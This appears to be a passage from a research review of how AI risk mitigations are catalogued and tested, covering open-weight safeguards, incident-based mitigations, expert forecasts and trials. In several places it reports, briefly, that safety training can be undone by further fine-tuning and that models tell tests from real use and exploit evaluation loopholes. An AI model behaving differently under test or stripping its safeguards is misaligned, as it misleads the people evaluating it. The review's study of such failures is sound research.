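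Testing each mitigation separately cannot show which row applies, because the results would be 50 and 60 in all three. That requires running the same attempts against A, against B and against both together. This is manageable for two mitigations, but ten can be switched on and off in 1,024 combinations, and nobody is likely to test them all.

Risk modellers handle some of this overlap with rules for drawing the diagram. Murray and colleagues leave out a step if it fails in the same ways as an earlier step. When two routes of attack share a step, they calculate that step once. These rules prevent the most obvious double counting, but their formula for alternative routes still assumes that the routes are independent. According to Touzet and colleagues, simple methods of quantifying safety cases often make a similar assumption about separate arguments. Modelling a risk therefore does not automatically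 solve the problem of overlap, but it does make the independence assumption visible, so a critic can change it and see how the result changes.

### Mitigations that need the developer to stay in control

Many mitigations assume that a developer runs its model on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. A mitigation that works well when the developer runs the model may do nothing once the weights are published.

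*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines where an existing framework for powerful models relies on the developer's control. The paper is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. The existing framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by level of risk. For the yellow zone, it relies on identity checks, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues point out that publishing the weights removes the developer's control over all three.

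The table sets out how several common mitigations fare, going by their account:

| Mitigation | While the developer hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | The developer can turn customers away | Only the sites that distribute or host the model can check |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The developer applies them to every request | Users can disable them, though they still help against accidental misuse |
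| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can watch for patterns and close accounts | The developer cannot see private copies |
| Repair or withdrawal | Takes effect for every user | Old copies remain, and users may ignore updates |
| Training the model to refuse | Holds until a user finds a way round it | A small amount of further training can undo it |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Largely survives further training, but users can supply the missing material |

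The contrast between the two columns is less sharp in practice than in the table. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model through an online service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use this to override safeguards too.

Mitigations inside the model differ greatly in how long they last. Unlearning has often hidden dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. In research that the framework cites, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough to defeat leading methods. Models whose training data never contained the dangerous material resist such attacks much better, and the studies found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. A list of mitigations against biological weapons could reasonably include both unlearning and data filtering, with one link each, although unlearning might last only a few hours in a published model.

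Data filtering does not stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it. Ziosi and colleagues also describe early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. On that evidence, filtering would deserve a strong link to biological weapons and a weak one to toxic content.

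A safeguard's durability matters even when few people have the skill to remove it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. If a model has been published, one skilled team can remove its safeguards and share the altered copy for ordinary users to download. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people who try to remove a safeguard fail. That would be an excellent result for a hosted model, but with a published model, the one person who succeeds can make the safeguard irrelevant for everyone else.

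Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by what a capable attacker could turn it into. Full publication is appropriate only if the risk that remains after mitigation is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. In the yellow zone, they suggest alternatives such as staged release or access for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3, giving approved security partners access first and publishing the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

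Publishing the weights makes some other mitigations easier. Outside researchers can inspect the model without asking permission, and defenders can run it on their own machines to look for weaknesses in software. Independent scrutiny may therefore have a stronger link to a risk when the model is published, while monitoring and identity checks have weaker links.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that developers can manage the risks of published weights. Its framework is most convincing where it goes against that interest, as when it concedes that nobody can reverse a release and that current safeguards often fail. It does not estimate how much any mitigation lowers a risk, and it leaves out loss of control because its writers found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. For someone matching risks to mitigations, the framework is mainly useful for identifying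 who has to be in control for each entry to work.

### What a bare link is good for

A catalogue of mitigations is meant to help people find options, and they still have to decide which ones to use. Saeri and colleagues said they had not evaluated the effect of the 831 mitigations they catalogued.

Modelling every pair is also impractical. For cyberattacks alone, Murray and colleagues got 560 possible scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. A panel of experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. At that pace, one panel would need almost 47 years to model all 560, and the AI systems would have changed long before it finished. Many of the combinations are implausible, so Murray and colleagues picked a small set, acknowledging that they gave up breadth for depth.

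Their method also suits only harms with a definite sequence of events and a measurable result, and they don't claim that it works for bias or effects on jobs. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem. If researchers accepted only modelled links, most of the 24 risk subdomains, including discrimination, would have no accepted links.

The numbers in a risk model are largely judgements. To check their process, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it is only one reviewer. They also tried using language models in place of experts, and found that estimates based on two similar tests differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimates were consistent, but both could still be wrong. A link with no number attached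 avoids a problem that Touzet and colleagues warn about, which is that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

Links between risks and mitigations help someone who looks up a risk and reads the entries, but the number of links is a less reliable guide to protection. A risk with 60 links may be no better protected than a risk with six, because the 60 may include tests that nobody acts on, filters that overlap and checks that stop when the developer publishes the model's weights.

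A catalogue could record more than a bare link without including a full model of the risk. It could state which step a mitigation blocks, who has to act for it to work and what conditions it needs. None of these requires a probability, and Murray and colleagues argue that laying out the steps is useful even without numbers. A team could then model a few serious scenarios, find the step that is hardest for an attacker, and search the catalogue for mitigations that make it even harder. The team could not rank all the entries this way, and Jackson and colleagues observe that scenarios without probabilities are difficult to use for deciding which mitigation should come first.

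Coders would also have to fill in the extra fields, and coders working on company reports already disagreed about which mitigation a passage described. They would probably disagree more about which step the mitigation blocks, since many documents don't include that information. Steps are easier to identify in reports of real accidents, because they have already happened and somebody may have written them down.

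## Mitigations taken from real AI incidents, March 2026

In March 2026, Popchanovska and colleagues extended the 2025 taxonomy using news reports of real AI failures. They objected that the taxonomy rested only on published literature, and argued that categories drawn from what organisations did after a failure would be better grounded.

The objection has some force, since lists of recommended practices rarely include withdrawing a chatbot, paying a customer or fighting a lawsuit, though companies do all three. But some of the 13 source documents do describe practice, such as the AI Safety Index, which reviewed six companies. Saeri and colleagues also set out to collect mitigations that organisations could implement, so court judgments and government fines were mostly outside their scope. Practice is not always a good guide either, since a company responding to a scandal may just be following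 its lawyers' advice.

### News reports from three databases

The reports come from three public databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news stories from around the world. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit articles, which editors review. The AIAAIC Repository is an independent collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms.

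The databases define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AIID includes alleged harms and near misses, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, while the OECD's definition requires harm to have occurred. Popchanovska and colleagues noted such differences but combined the databases because all three document actual or potential harm.

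The combined collection has 9,705 articles, but several articles can cover the same incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in the AIID, with one to 58 reports per incident. One frequent submitter told them about stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. Popchanovska and colleagues describe no step for merging articles about the same event, so a famous failure could count dozens of times. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, avoided this by grouping records from the same three databases into 9,001 incidents and counting any later lawsuit as part of the original incident.

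### Extracting and labelling the responses

Popchanovska and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and list the mitigations it reported, using only what the text explicitly stated. The model found at least one in 6,893 articles, or 71%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 6,902.)

Nine entries come from one article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. Some are clearly actions, such as removing more than 50 channels and stopping advertisements on more than 3.5 million videos. One is an apology, and two record only what YouTube said, including its statement that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. Articles often don't show whether a company kept such a promise.

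The prompt excerpt in the paper also instructs the model on what to rely on "when suggesting future preventive actions". The YouTube entries include no suggestions, but the paper does not explain how the team separated suggestions from reported actions. Any suggestions that remained would be proposals, which the team wanted to avoid.

The model next sorted the extracted mitigations into draft categories, in batches of 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared the drafts with the 2025 taxonomy by hand and grouped whatever did not match into nine new subcategories. They added two of these to existing categories, one for incident investigation and one for training and supportive measures, such as counselling for victims. The other seven formed four new categories. Finally, the model labelled each text with up to five of the 32 subcategories, averaging about 3.5.

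The team checked the labels on 300 randomly chosen texts and revised the prompts until the results seemed accurate enough. A label counted as accurate if the researchers agreed on it. The paper doesn't report how many labels passed or how often the researchers disagreed at first. It does report that changing the prompt moved each category's share by only 1–3%. This shows that the results are stable, but they could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake under several prompts.

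An earlier study did publish figures on how reliable its labels were. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sorted the responses to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents into ten types of action. Three people coded a sample of 200 incidents with 93% agreement on the actions, and the model's labels were 87% accurate against theirs. The 2026 taxonomy has 32 subcategories, which are probably harder to choose among than ten, so its labels may well be less reliable.

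### What the 67% increase counts

Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67% expansion of the original subcategories. The table shows that the figure comes from the number of labels assigned.

| What is counted | In the 2025 taxonomy | Added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Subcategories | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Labels assigned to the articles | 14,365 | 9,629 | 67% |

The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) went to subcategories that the 2025 taxonomy did not have. Those 9,629 labels equal 67% of the other 14,365, but their share of the total is the more useful figure.

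Even the 40% depends on where the team drew its category boundaries. The 2025 taxonomy already had a subcategory for incident response and recovery, and the MIT team's examples of mitigations include emergency shutdown procedures, so a coder could reasonably have put the withdrawal of a faulty chatbot in that subcategory. Repeated coverage of one event also affects the figure, since an incident with 58 articles would contribute about 200 labels at the average of 3.5 per article.

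### The four added categories

**Corrective and restrictive actions** limit an AI system or its use. In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses this as an example of how a company can respond to an emergency. Switching off a feature belongs to the first subcategory, system and feature restrictions. The second, usage and access limitations, restricts where or how people use a system, such as by pausing its release in one country.

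**Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions** come from courts, police, regulators and legislators. Two New York lawyers, for example, had to pay $5,000 after they submitted a brief with six citations that ChatGPT had made up. Regulators' actions have their own subcategory, which Xiao and colleagues illustrate with the US Federal Trade Commission's five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid using facial recognition.

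**Financial, economic and market controls** impose costs, compensate people or restrict access to a market. DoorDash, a food delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices. A government could also refuse to buy a product, or a company could voluntarily stop selling it.

This category overlaps with the legal one because both definitions include settlements. DoorDash's payment could therefore receive two new labels, although it was one response to one complaint.

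**Avoidance and denial** covers organisations that reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred. When Tesla was sued over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, it published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

The legal category adds action by people outside the company, which the 2025 catalogue mostly lacks. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, regulators and other government bodies took part in 101 of the 114 cases that ended in penalties. Someone responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51% of incidents, while 6% led to compensation and 4% to the end of a product or feature. The last two shares are rough, since the model's error rate was larger than either. Still, these responses differ greatly from the 831 proposed mitigations, where the most common subcategories were testing and auditing, and risk management.

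### Is denial a mitigation?

Popchanovska and colleagues write that denial aims to limit liability "rather than directly reducing or correcting the underlying harm". By that description, denial is not a mitigation, because it protects the company from a lawsuit without reducing the risk to people the system might hurt next.

Denial might even increase the risk, because a company that insists its product is safe has less reason to repair it. But some denials are correct. If a driver caused a crash, the carmaker may have nothing to fix. A model usually cannot distinguish correct denials from false ones using a single news article.

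Other cases are less clear. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The reply shifts the blame to the hospital, but tailoring the model might also reduce the errors.

Denials are worth recording, since leaving them out would make organisations look more helpful than they were. But they should be kept apart from mitigations, because otherwise a risk that companies often deny would seem to have many mitigations. Xiao and colleagues have a similar problem, because they count both denials and apologies as communication and list them under "Acknowledgment".

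### Did the responses work?

Popchanovska and colleagues recorded how organisations responded to incidents, but did not measure whether harm fell or recurred afterwards, even though the paper's title is about what works. They describe the taxonomy as "primarily descriptive and evaluative". Their claim to inform "evidence-based interventions" is therefore sound only if "evidence" means evidence that somebody took the action.

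The paper's examples show that one kind of harm, lawyers citing invented cases, recurred after the New York case in 2023. A Texas lawyer received a $2,000 penalty for fake citations in 2024, and a Utah lawyer had to donate $1,000 in 2025. A California law firm had to pay $31,000. The penalties did not end the problem, but they may have reduced it. Many more lawyers were probably using chatbots by 2025, and nobody knows how many would have submitted invented cases without the earlier penalties.

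Counting incidents before and after a response would not show whether it worked. The number of reports in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but according to TIME, this is partly because people reported more incidents. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without the response, with the same effort made to find failures in both.

Researchers can run such a test in a laboratory. *AIR* (2026) presents a system that detects when an AI agent has caused an incident, repairs the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. When the researchers switched off the rule-writing step, incidents recurred significantly more often in later rounds. This comparison, which news reports cannot provide, is evidence that the rules work on those agents and tasks.

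A response can also work for one product and leave the wider risk almost unchanged. Microsoft stopped its chatbot Tay from posting racist messages by shutting it down, but this had no effect on a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that also gave racist replies. Allmendinger and colleagues make the same point about companies' own products, since a mitigation usually fixes one failure of one system while other systems remain exposed to the same type of risk.

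The paper also doesn't link mitigations to risks. Popchanovska and colleagues write that they map each failure category to mitigation strategies, but their published taxonomy contains only types of mitigation. The articles could supply the links, because each one describes both a failure and the response to it. MIT's incident tracker already codes AIID incidents against the 24 risk subdomains, so someone could combine those codes with the paper's mitigation labels. This would link risks to the responses that followed them, but it wouldn't be evidence that the responses worked.

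### What never reaches the news

The databases contain only reported incidents, and the MIT team warns in slides hosted on NIST's website that most harm from AI goes unreported. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and language also affects which incidents the databases include. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes searching news sources in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents that the AIID had missed.

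Someone may have responded to the incidents in the 2,812 articles with no extracted mitigation, because a company may repair a fault quietly or act after the article is written. The data also probably contain too many statements and too few slow remedies, since an article from the first day will probably quote a spokesperson, while a settlement may come years later.

Successful prevention is even harder to find. Suppose a bank's identity checks stop 990 of 1,000 attempted frauds. Journalists might cover one of the ten that succeed, and the recorded response would be a refund or an arrest. The checks that stopped the other 990 would not appear in the data. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of reported incidents happened before deployment, so a test that stops a dangerous release would rarely leave a record. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted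 system for reporting near misses, while other high-risk industries use such systems to learn from failures that almost happened.

### Risks with and without a record

The tracker's figures show where incident reports can help most. Malicious actors account for 35% of reported incidents and failures of AI systems for 22%. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A model assigned these categories, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of only ten reports. Still, coding errors are unlikely to explain an imbalance this large.

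Incident reports can show which mitigations are possible for these common harms when nobody knows who is responsible. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of AIID incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the school taught students about the consequences, and the police investigated but could not recover the images. Most of the 831 proposed mitigations would have been little use there because a known developer or deployer has to carry them out.

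All but a few of the 24 subdomains have recorded incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of these subdomains among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US financial regulator. But a subdomain's recorded incidents may not include its worst harms. Articles about minor hacking attempts, for example, fall under "cyberattacks and weapons" but give little information about how to prevent a pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with AI.

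No such pandemic has happened, so no news report describes how an organisation responded to one. The responses common in incident reports, such as refunding customers or recalling cars, would also be a poor model, because a company cannot recall a pathogen. People have to choose mitigations for such harms before there is any practice to observe, so the objection to relying on published proposals is weakest for these harms.

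## What experts and reviews of the evidence say about effect, 2026

Researchers can ask experts what they expect mitigations to achieve, even for harms that nobody has yet responded to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that did this. In three rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts made estimates, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could then revise their estimates. The results were published in June 2026. The study covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

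### Two scenarios for the next five years

For each risk, the experts estimated how much harm it would do by late 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further mitigations specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert could judge that a risk would probably do moderate damage but had a 15% chance of being catastrophic.

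Catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. The team raised it from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. A 12% chance of catastrophe may therefore mean very expensive cybercrime to one expert and a pandemic to another.

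Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The table shows five risks that started high. The last column is approximate because of rounding.

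| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall as a share of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Competitive dynamics has the largest relative fall in the table. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it as a risk, and catalogues written for single developers can do little about it. The scenario includes government action, so the experts may have been thinking of rules that bind every competitor.

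Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or a risk that starts high may have more room to fall. A high starting point can't be the whole explanation, since competitive dynamics started about four percentage points below weapons and cyberattacks and still fell by at least as much. But the 95% interval around the starting figure for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the comparison is imprecise.

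### Why the estimate credits no single mitigation

The team deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, because a more precise one, such as a share of GDP spent on safety, might have steered the answers. The team also acknowledges that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured a licensing law for developers of powerful models, and another better filters and more testing at the same companies. The average combines their answers, so it does not estimate the effect of either policy.

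The first figure assumes business as usual, which includes the mitigations companies and governments already use, such as the filters and refusal training in today's chatbots. The difference between the scenarios therefore measures only what experts expected from further effort, and a mitigation that had already achieved most of its effect would add almost nothing to it.

Average estimated severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and all 24 falls were statistically significant. This is weak evidence that mitigations work, because anyone who estimates harm with and without sensible extra effort will nearly always estimate less harm with it. The narrow range is more interesting because it may mean that many experts took a similar amount off each risk without having a particular mitigation in mind.

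The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the relative falls, which would stay the same if the experts exaggerated both scenarios in the same proportion.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or how hard each risk is to reduce, which is the main limit of their study for someone filling in a table of risks and mitigations. They suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether they agreed that each of 27 mitigations would help, but not how much. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by asking a panel how much a named mitigation would lower the chance of a defined harm.

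### How far researchers have tested protections for young people

Researchers have recorded which mitigations have been tested in one area, AI safety for young people. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026. They classified the mitigations using the 23 subcategories of the 2025 MIT taxonomy, linked each one to the risks it addressed, and recorded the stage it had reached. The 831-entry catalogue included neither the links to risks nor the stages.

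The 52 mitigations include taking word definitions from a verified dictionary instead of letting a model write them, and not using a system that predicts child abuse until outsiders have audited it. A mitigation that exists only as an idea counts as proposed. The later stages are designed, implemented and evaluated, and the table counts each mitigation once, at the highest stage it reached.

| What is counted | Proposed | Designed | Implemented | Evaluated | No mitigation found |
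|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 mitigations | 24 (46%) | 1 (2%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (25%) | – |
| 80 links between a mitigation and a risk | 40 (50%) | 1 (1%) | 25 (31%) | 14 (18%) | – |
| 36 risks | 11 (31%) | 1 (3%) | 9 (25%) | 10 (28%) | 5 (14%) |

Of the 36 risks, 31 (86%) are linked to at least one mitigation, but only ten (28%) have a mitigation that anyone has evaluated. The 13 evaluated mitigations have only 14 evaluated links in total, so almost every one has been evaluated for a single risk.

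The row for risks is less reliable than the other two. Elsewhere Saha and colleagues count 34 risks and name only one with no proposed mitigation, the reuse of children's data for purposes the family never agreed to. One researcher did the coding and discussed it each week with a colleague, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between coders.

Even when the link between a risk and a mitigation has been evaluated, the evaluation may provide little evidence about harm. Saha and colleagues found that evaluations often measured technical performance, such as how accurately a classifier sorts messages. Privacy lessons improved young people's knowledge and the precautions they reported taking, but the evaluations didn't show that they later came to less harm. Other evaluations found that a mitigation failed. For example, classifiers trained to spot sexual risk in conversations with adults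 posing as minors did poorly on young people's real private messages.

In one study, a mitigation made the risk worse for weaker students. Teachers worry that students will let a chatbot do their work, so researchers tried writing support that guided students step by step instead of giving them the answer. Weaker students came to rely on the AI more, because the long feedback was hard to get through during a lesson.

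None of the 100 studies tested a safeguard after users had time to adapt to it, although some describe children rephrasing prompts to get past safeguards. None followed users of companion chatbots long enough to learn whether natural stopping points or reminders to contact friends reduce dependence.

Saha and colleagues found no mitigations under model security, model alignment, whistleblower protection or governance disclosure. They explain that research on children takes the model as given and is done by different people from those who shape models. The search also plays a part, since 71 of the 100 studies come from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, where work on model weights wouldn't fit. Because of the search, the shares describe published academic research. A chatbot company may have tested its own protections for teenagers without publishing the results.

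### What developers say limits their mitigations

Building a mitigation is often easier than finding out whether it works, according to interviews with 35 people who build AI agents at IBM (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026, *The Perils of Agency*). Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk their team had tried to reduce and explained the mitigations on either side.

Ten of the 35 had trouble assessing the risk. One, who worked on an agent for legal compliance, saw almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Another couldn't get enough examples specific to a client's business. Some doubted that standard benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) would match what happens once an agent is working with live systems.

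Running the benchmarks in IBM's Risk Atlas before and after a mitigation shows little about the mitigation's effect if the benchmarks don't resemble the agent's job.

Thirteen developers said that mature mitigations for agents did not exist yet, and 17 worried that the ones they had were inconsistent. Many teams use a second language model to check the first one's work. The second model can also make unpredictable mistakes, and one developer called it "another point of failure". A developer whose team had added a disclaimer called that "a crappy solution".

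The dependable mitigations tended to restrict the agent. Developers removed tools, required a person to approve actions, or replaced free planning with a fixed sequence of steps. Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between mitigation and performance, because an agent with fewer tools is less useful.

How well a limit on an agent works depends heavily on how a team imposes it. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, which doesn't take an elaborate trial to show, but an agent that is only instructed not to delete files may do so anyway. Several developers had this worry about rules written as instructions. A catalogue would probably list both limits as restrictions on what an agent may do.

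Mitigations also need upkeep. Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned engineering costs, which continue after release as attackers find new methods. Fifteen described risks in components that other teams owned. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that its makers had no plans to fix soon, so the team had to look for a workaround.

The counts include only developers who raised a subject in conversation, so others may have had the same problem without mentioning it. All the developers work for one company, and Lee and colleagues recruited people experienced in reducing risks in agents. Teams without that experience probably know even less about whether their mitigations work.

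### Safeguards against extreme misuse

Untested mitigations could lead to the most deaths when used against the risks at the top of the Delphi study. In August 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review of safeguards against people outside governments who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The review covers five practices and describes how developers use each one, what empirical evidence there is and where it falls short.

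The table below sorts the evidence by practice because no single kind of test suits all five. Its first two columns follow the review, and the third gives one way to test each practice.

| Level | Practice | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Train two models, one on filtered data, and compare what they can do |
| Model | Post-training techniques, such as training a model to refuse | Attack the model and count the successes |
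| Deployment | Monitoring | Hide staged misuse among ordinary requests and count how much the monitor catches |
| Deployment | Access control | Have testers apply for access under false pretences |
| Governance | Evaluations before deployment | Compare the results with how the model behaves after release |

Only the first row allows a clean experiment, because the two models differ in nothing but their data. Training a model twice is expensive, so researchers are likely to use small models and hope that the result carries over to larger ones. Results from tests of monitoring and access control depend on how inventive the testers are, and they don't include real attackers who got through unnoticed.

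Evaluations differ from the other four practices because, as GovAI describes them, they inform decisions about release and about the design of safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of the most capable models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) refers to the "nascent state" of the mitigations it covers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent experts, describes progress in training safer models and monitoring their outputs. But it also says that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between uses.

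The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. It covers only risks from the most capable systems, leaving out subjects such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition had covered.

One of their findings affects nearly every row of the table above. Reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing is a mitigation, but it is also how developers measure other mitigations. If a model refuses dangerous requests more reliably when it recognises a test, refusal training will look more effective than it is, and the error will be hard to detect from the test results alone.

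Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The precaution was reasonable, but the companies could not measure the initial risk, so the episode provides no estimate of how much the safeguards reduced it.

The report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench mitigations that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A list of mitigations without evidence of effect makes it easier to entrench ineffective ones, since a legislator can turn any entry into a legal duty. But it can also reduce the harm from waiting, because it gives someone who has to act now a set of options to start from.

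### A direct test of one link

Saha and colleagues recommend that future studies name the risk a mitigation is meant to reduce, examine outcomes for young people as well as accuracy, and run for longer with schools, clinics and platforms. For example, a company that sells a homework chatbot to schools might add a classifier that looks for signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, and alerts a school counsellor. A study would then test whether the alerts reduce the risk that a pupil in crisis gets no help.

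The outcome to report is how many crises the school responds to, rather than how many the classifier detects. In an example with invented figures, 50 of 10,000 pupils are in crisis in a given month. The classifier flags two thirds of the 50, or 33 pupils, and wrongly flags 2% of the others, or 199, so about one in seven of its 232 alerts is real. If the counsellors have time to follow up 100 alerts and can't tell in advance which are real, they will reach about 14 pupils in crisis. The school therefore responds to 28% of crises, although the classifier detects 67%.

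A better outcome to measure is the share of pupils in crisis who got help from a person within a week. Some would have got it anyway, from a friend or a parent, so the researchers need a comparison group. They could randomly choose which schools get the alerts first and give them to the rest a year later. Confidential surveys of pupils in both groups would let them count the crises, including those the classifier missed.

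Suppose 20% of pupils in crisis find help without the alerts. If the counsellors help everyone they reach, the alerts would raise this to about 43%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 60 pupils in crisis in each group, or about 12,000 pupils per group in total. In practice they would need more, since pupils at the same school resemble one another. The required numbers would rise quickly if the alerts had a smaller effect.

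The trial should also measure the harm the alerts cause. In this example, 199 pupils a month wrongly come under suspicion, and some systems alert parents even where that could put a child in danger. Pupils may learn which phrases trigger an alert and avoid them, or move to another chatbot, so the researchers would have to compare the trial's last months with its first. A different team should then repeat the trial in other schools, preferably without funding from the company.

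All this work would establish one link, for one kind of chatbot and one age group. The trial is feasible because crises among pupils are common enough to count. Nobody can run the same trial for an engineered pandemic, so researchers have to test an earlier step. For example, they could ask volunteers to use a model for a harmless task that needs similar skills, with the safeguard on for half of them and off for the rest.

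Testing a safeguard by trying to get past it can show that it helps, but showing that it is good enough is much harder. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row, and they would have to start again whenever somebody invented a new method of attack.

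## The catalogue of 2,206 mitigations and the gaps it shows, November 2026

In November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the AI Risk Mitigation Repository, which lists 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks. It codes which risks the mitigations were proposed for and who would carry them out, which researchers need to know before they can test a mitigation against a risk. A new taxonomy replaces the four categories and 23 subcategories of the 2025 draft.

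Older figures still circulate. The February 2026 version of the Initiative's page on how to reduce AI risks described 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, so it is worth checking which edition a quoted total comes from.

### Where the mitigations come from

When Saeri and colleagues released the 2025 draft, they said they would follow its quick scan with a systematic review, a search with written rules for where to look and what to include. They planned to cover peer-reviewed papers and grey literature (reports that governments, companies and non-profits publish outside academic journals) and to consult experts.

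With more documents, the totals depend less on any one of them. In the 2025 draft, NIST's Generative AI Profile supplied 203 of the 831 entries, or 24%. If the 2025 entries carried over unchanged, the profile's share of the 2,206 entries would be 9%, and the combined share of NIST and the UK government would fall from 45% to 17%.

The number of documents grew faster than the number of mitigations, so the average fell from 64 entries per document in the 2025 draft to 47 in the new catalogue. The added documents are therefore probably shorter lists, or lists that describe their mitigations in less detail.

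The total counts entries, and several entries can describe the same mitigation. The 2025 draft counted equivalent mitigations from different documents separately, as the Initiative's risk catalogue does with risks, so the number of entries for a kind of mitigation measures how often documents mention it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the risk catalogue "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", which describes a catalogue of mitigations equally well.

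### Two axes

The 2025 taxonomy defined some subcategories by purpose and others by method. "Environmental impact management" covered anything that dealt with a particular concern, while "staged deployment" covered a particular way of releasing a model. Releasing a model in stages to learn how it affected elections could have fit under either "staged deployment" or "societal impact assessment".

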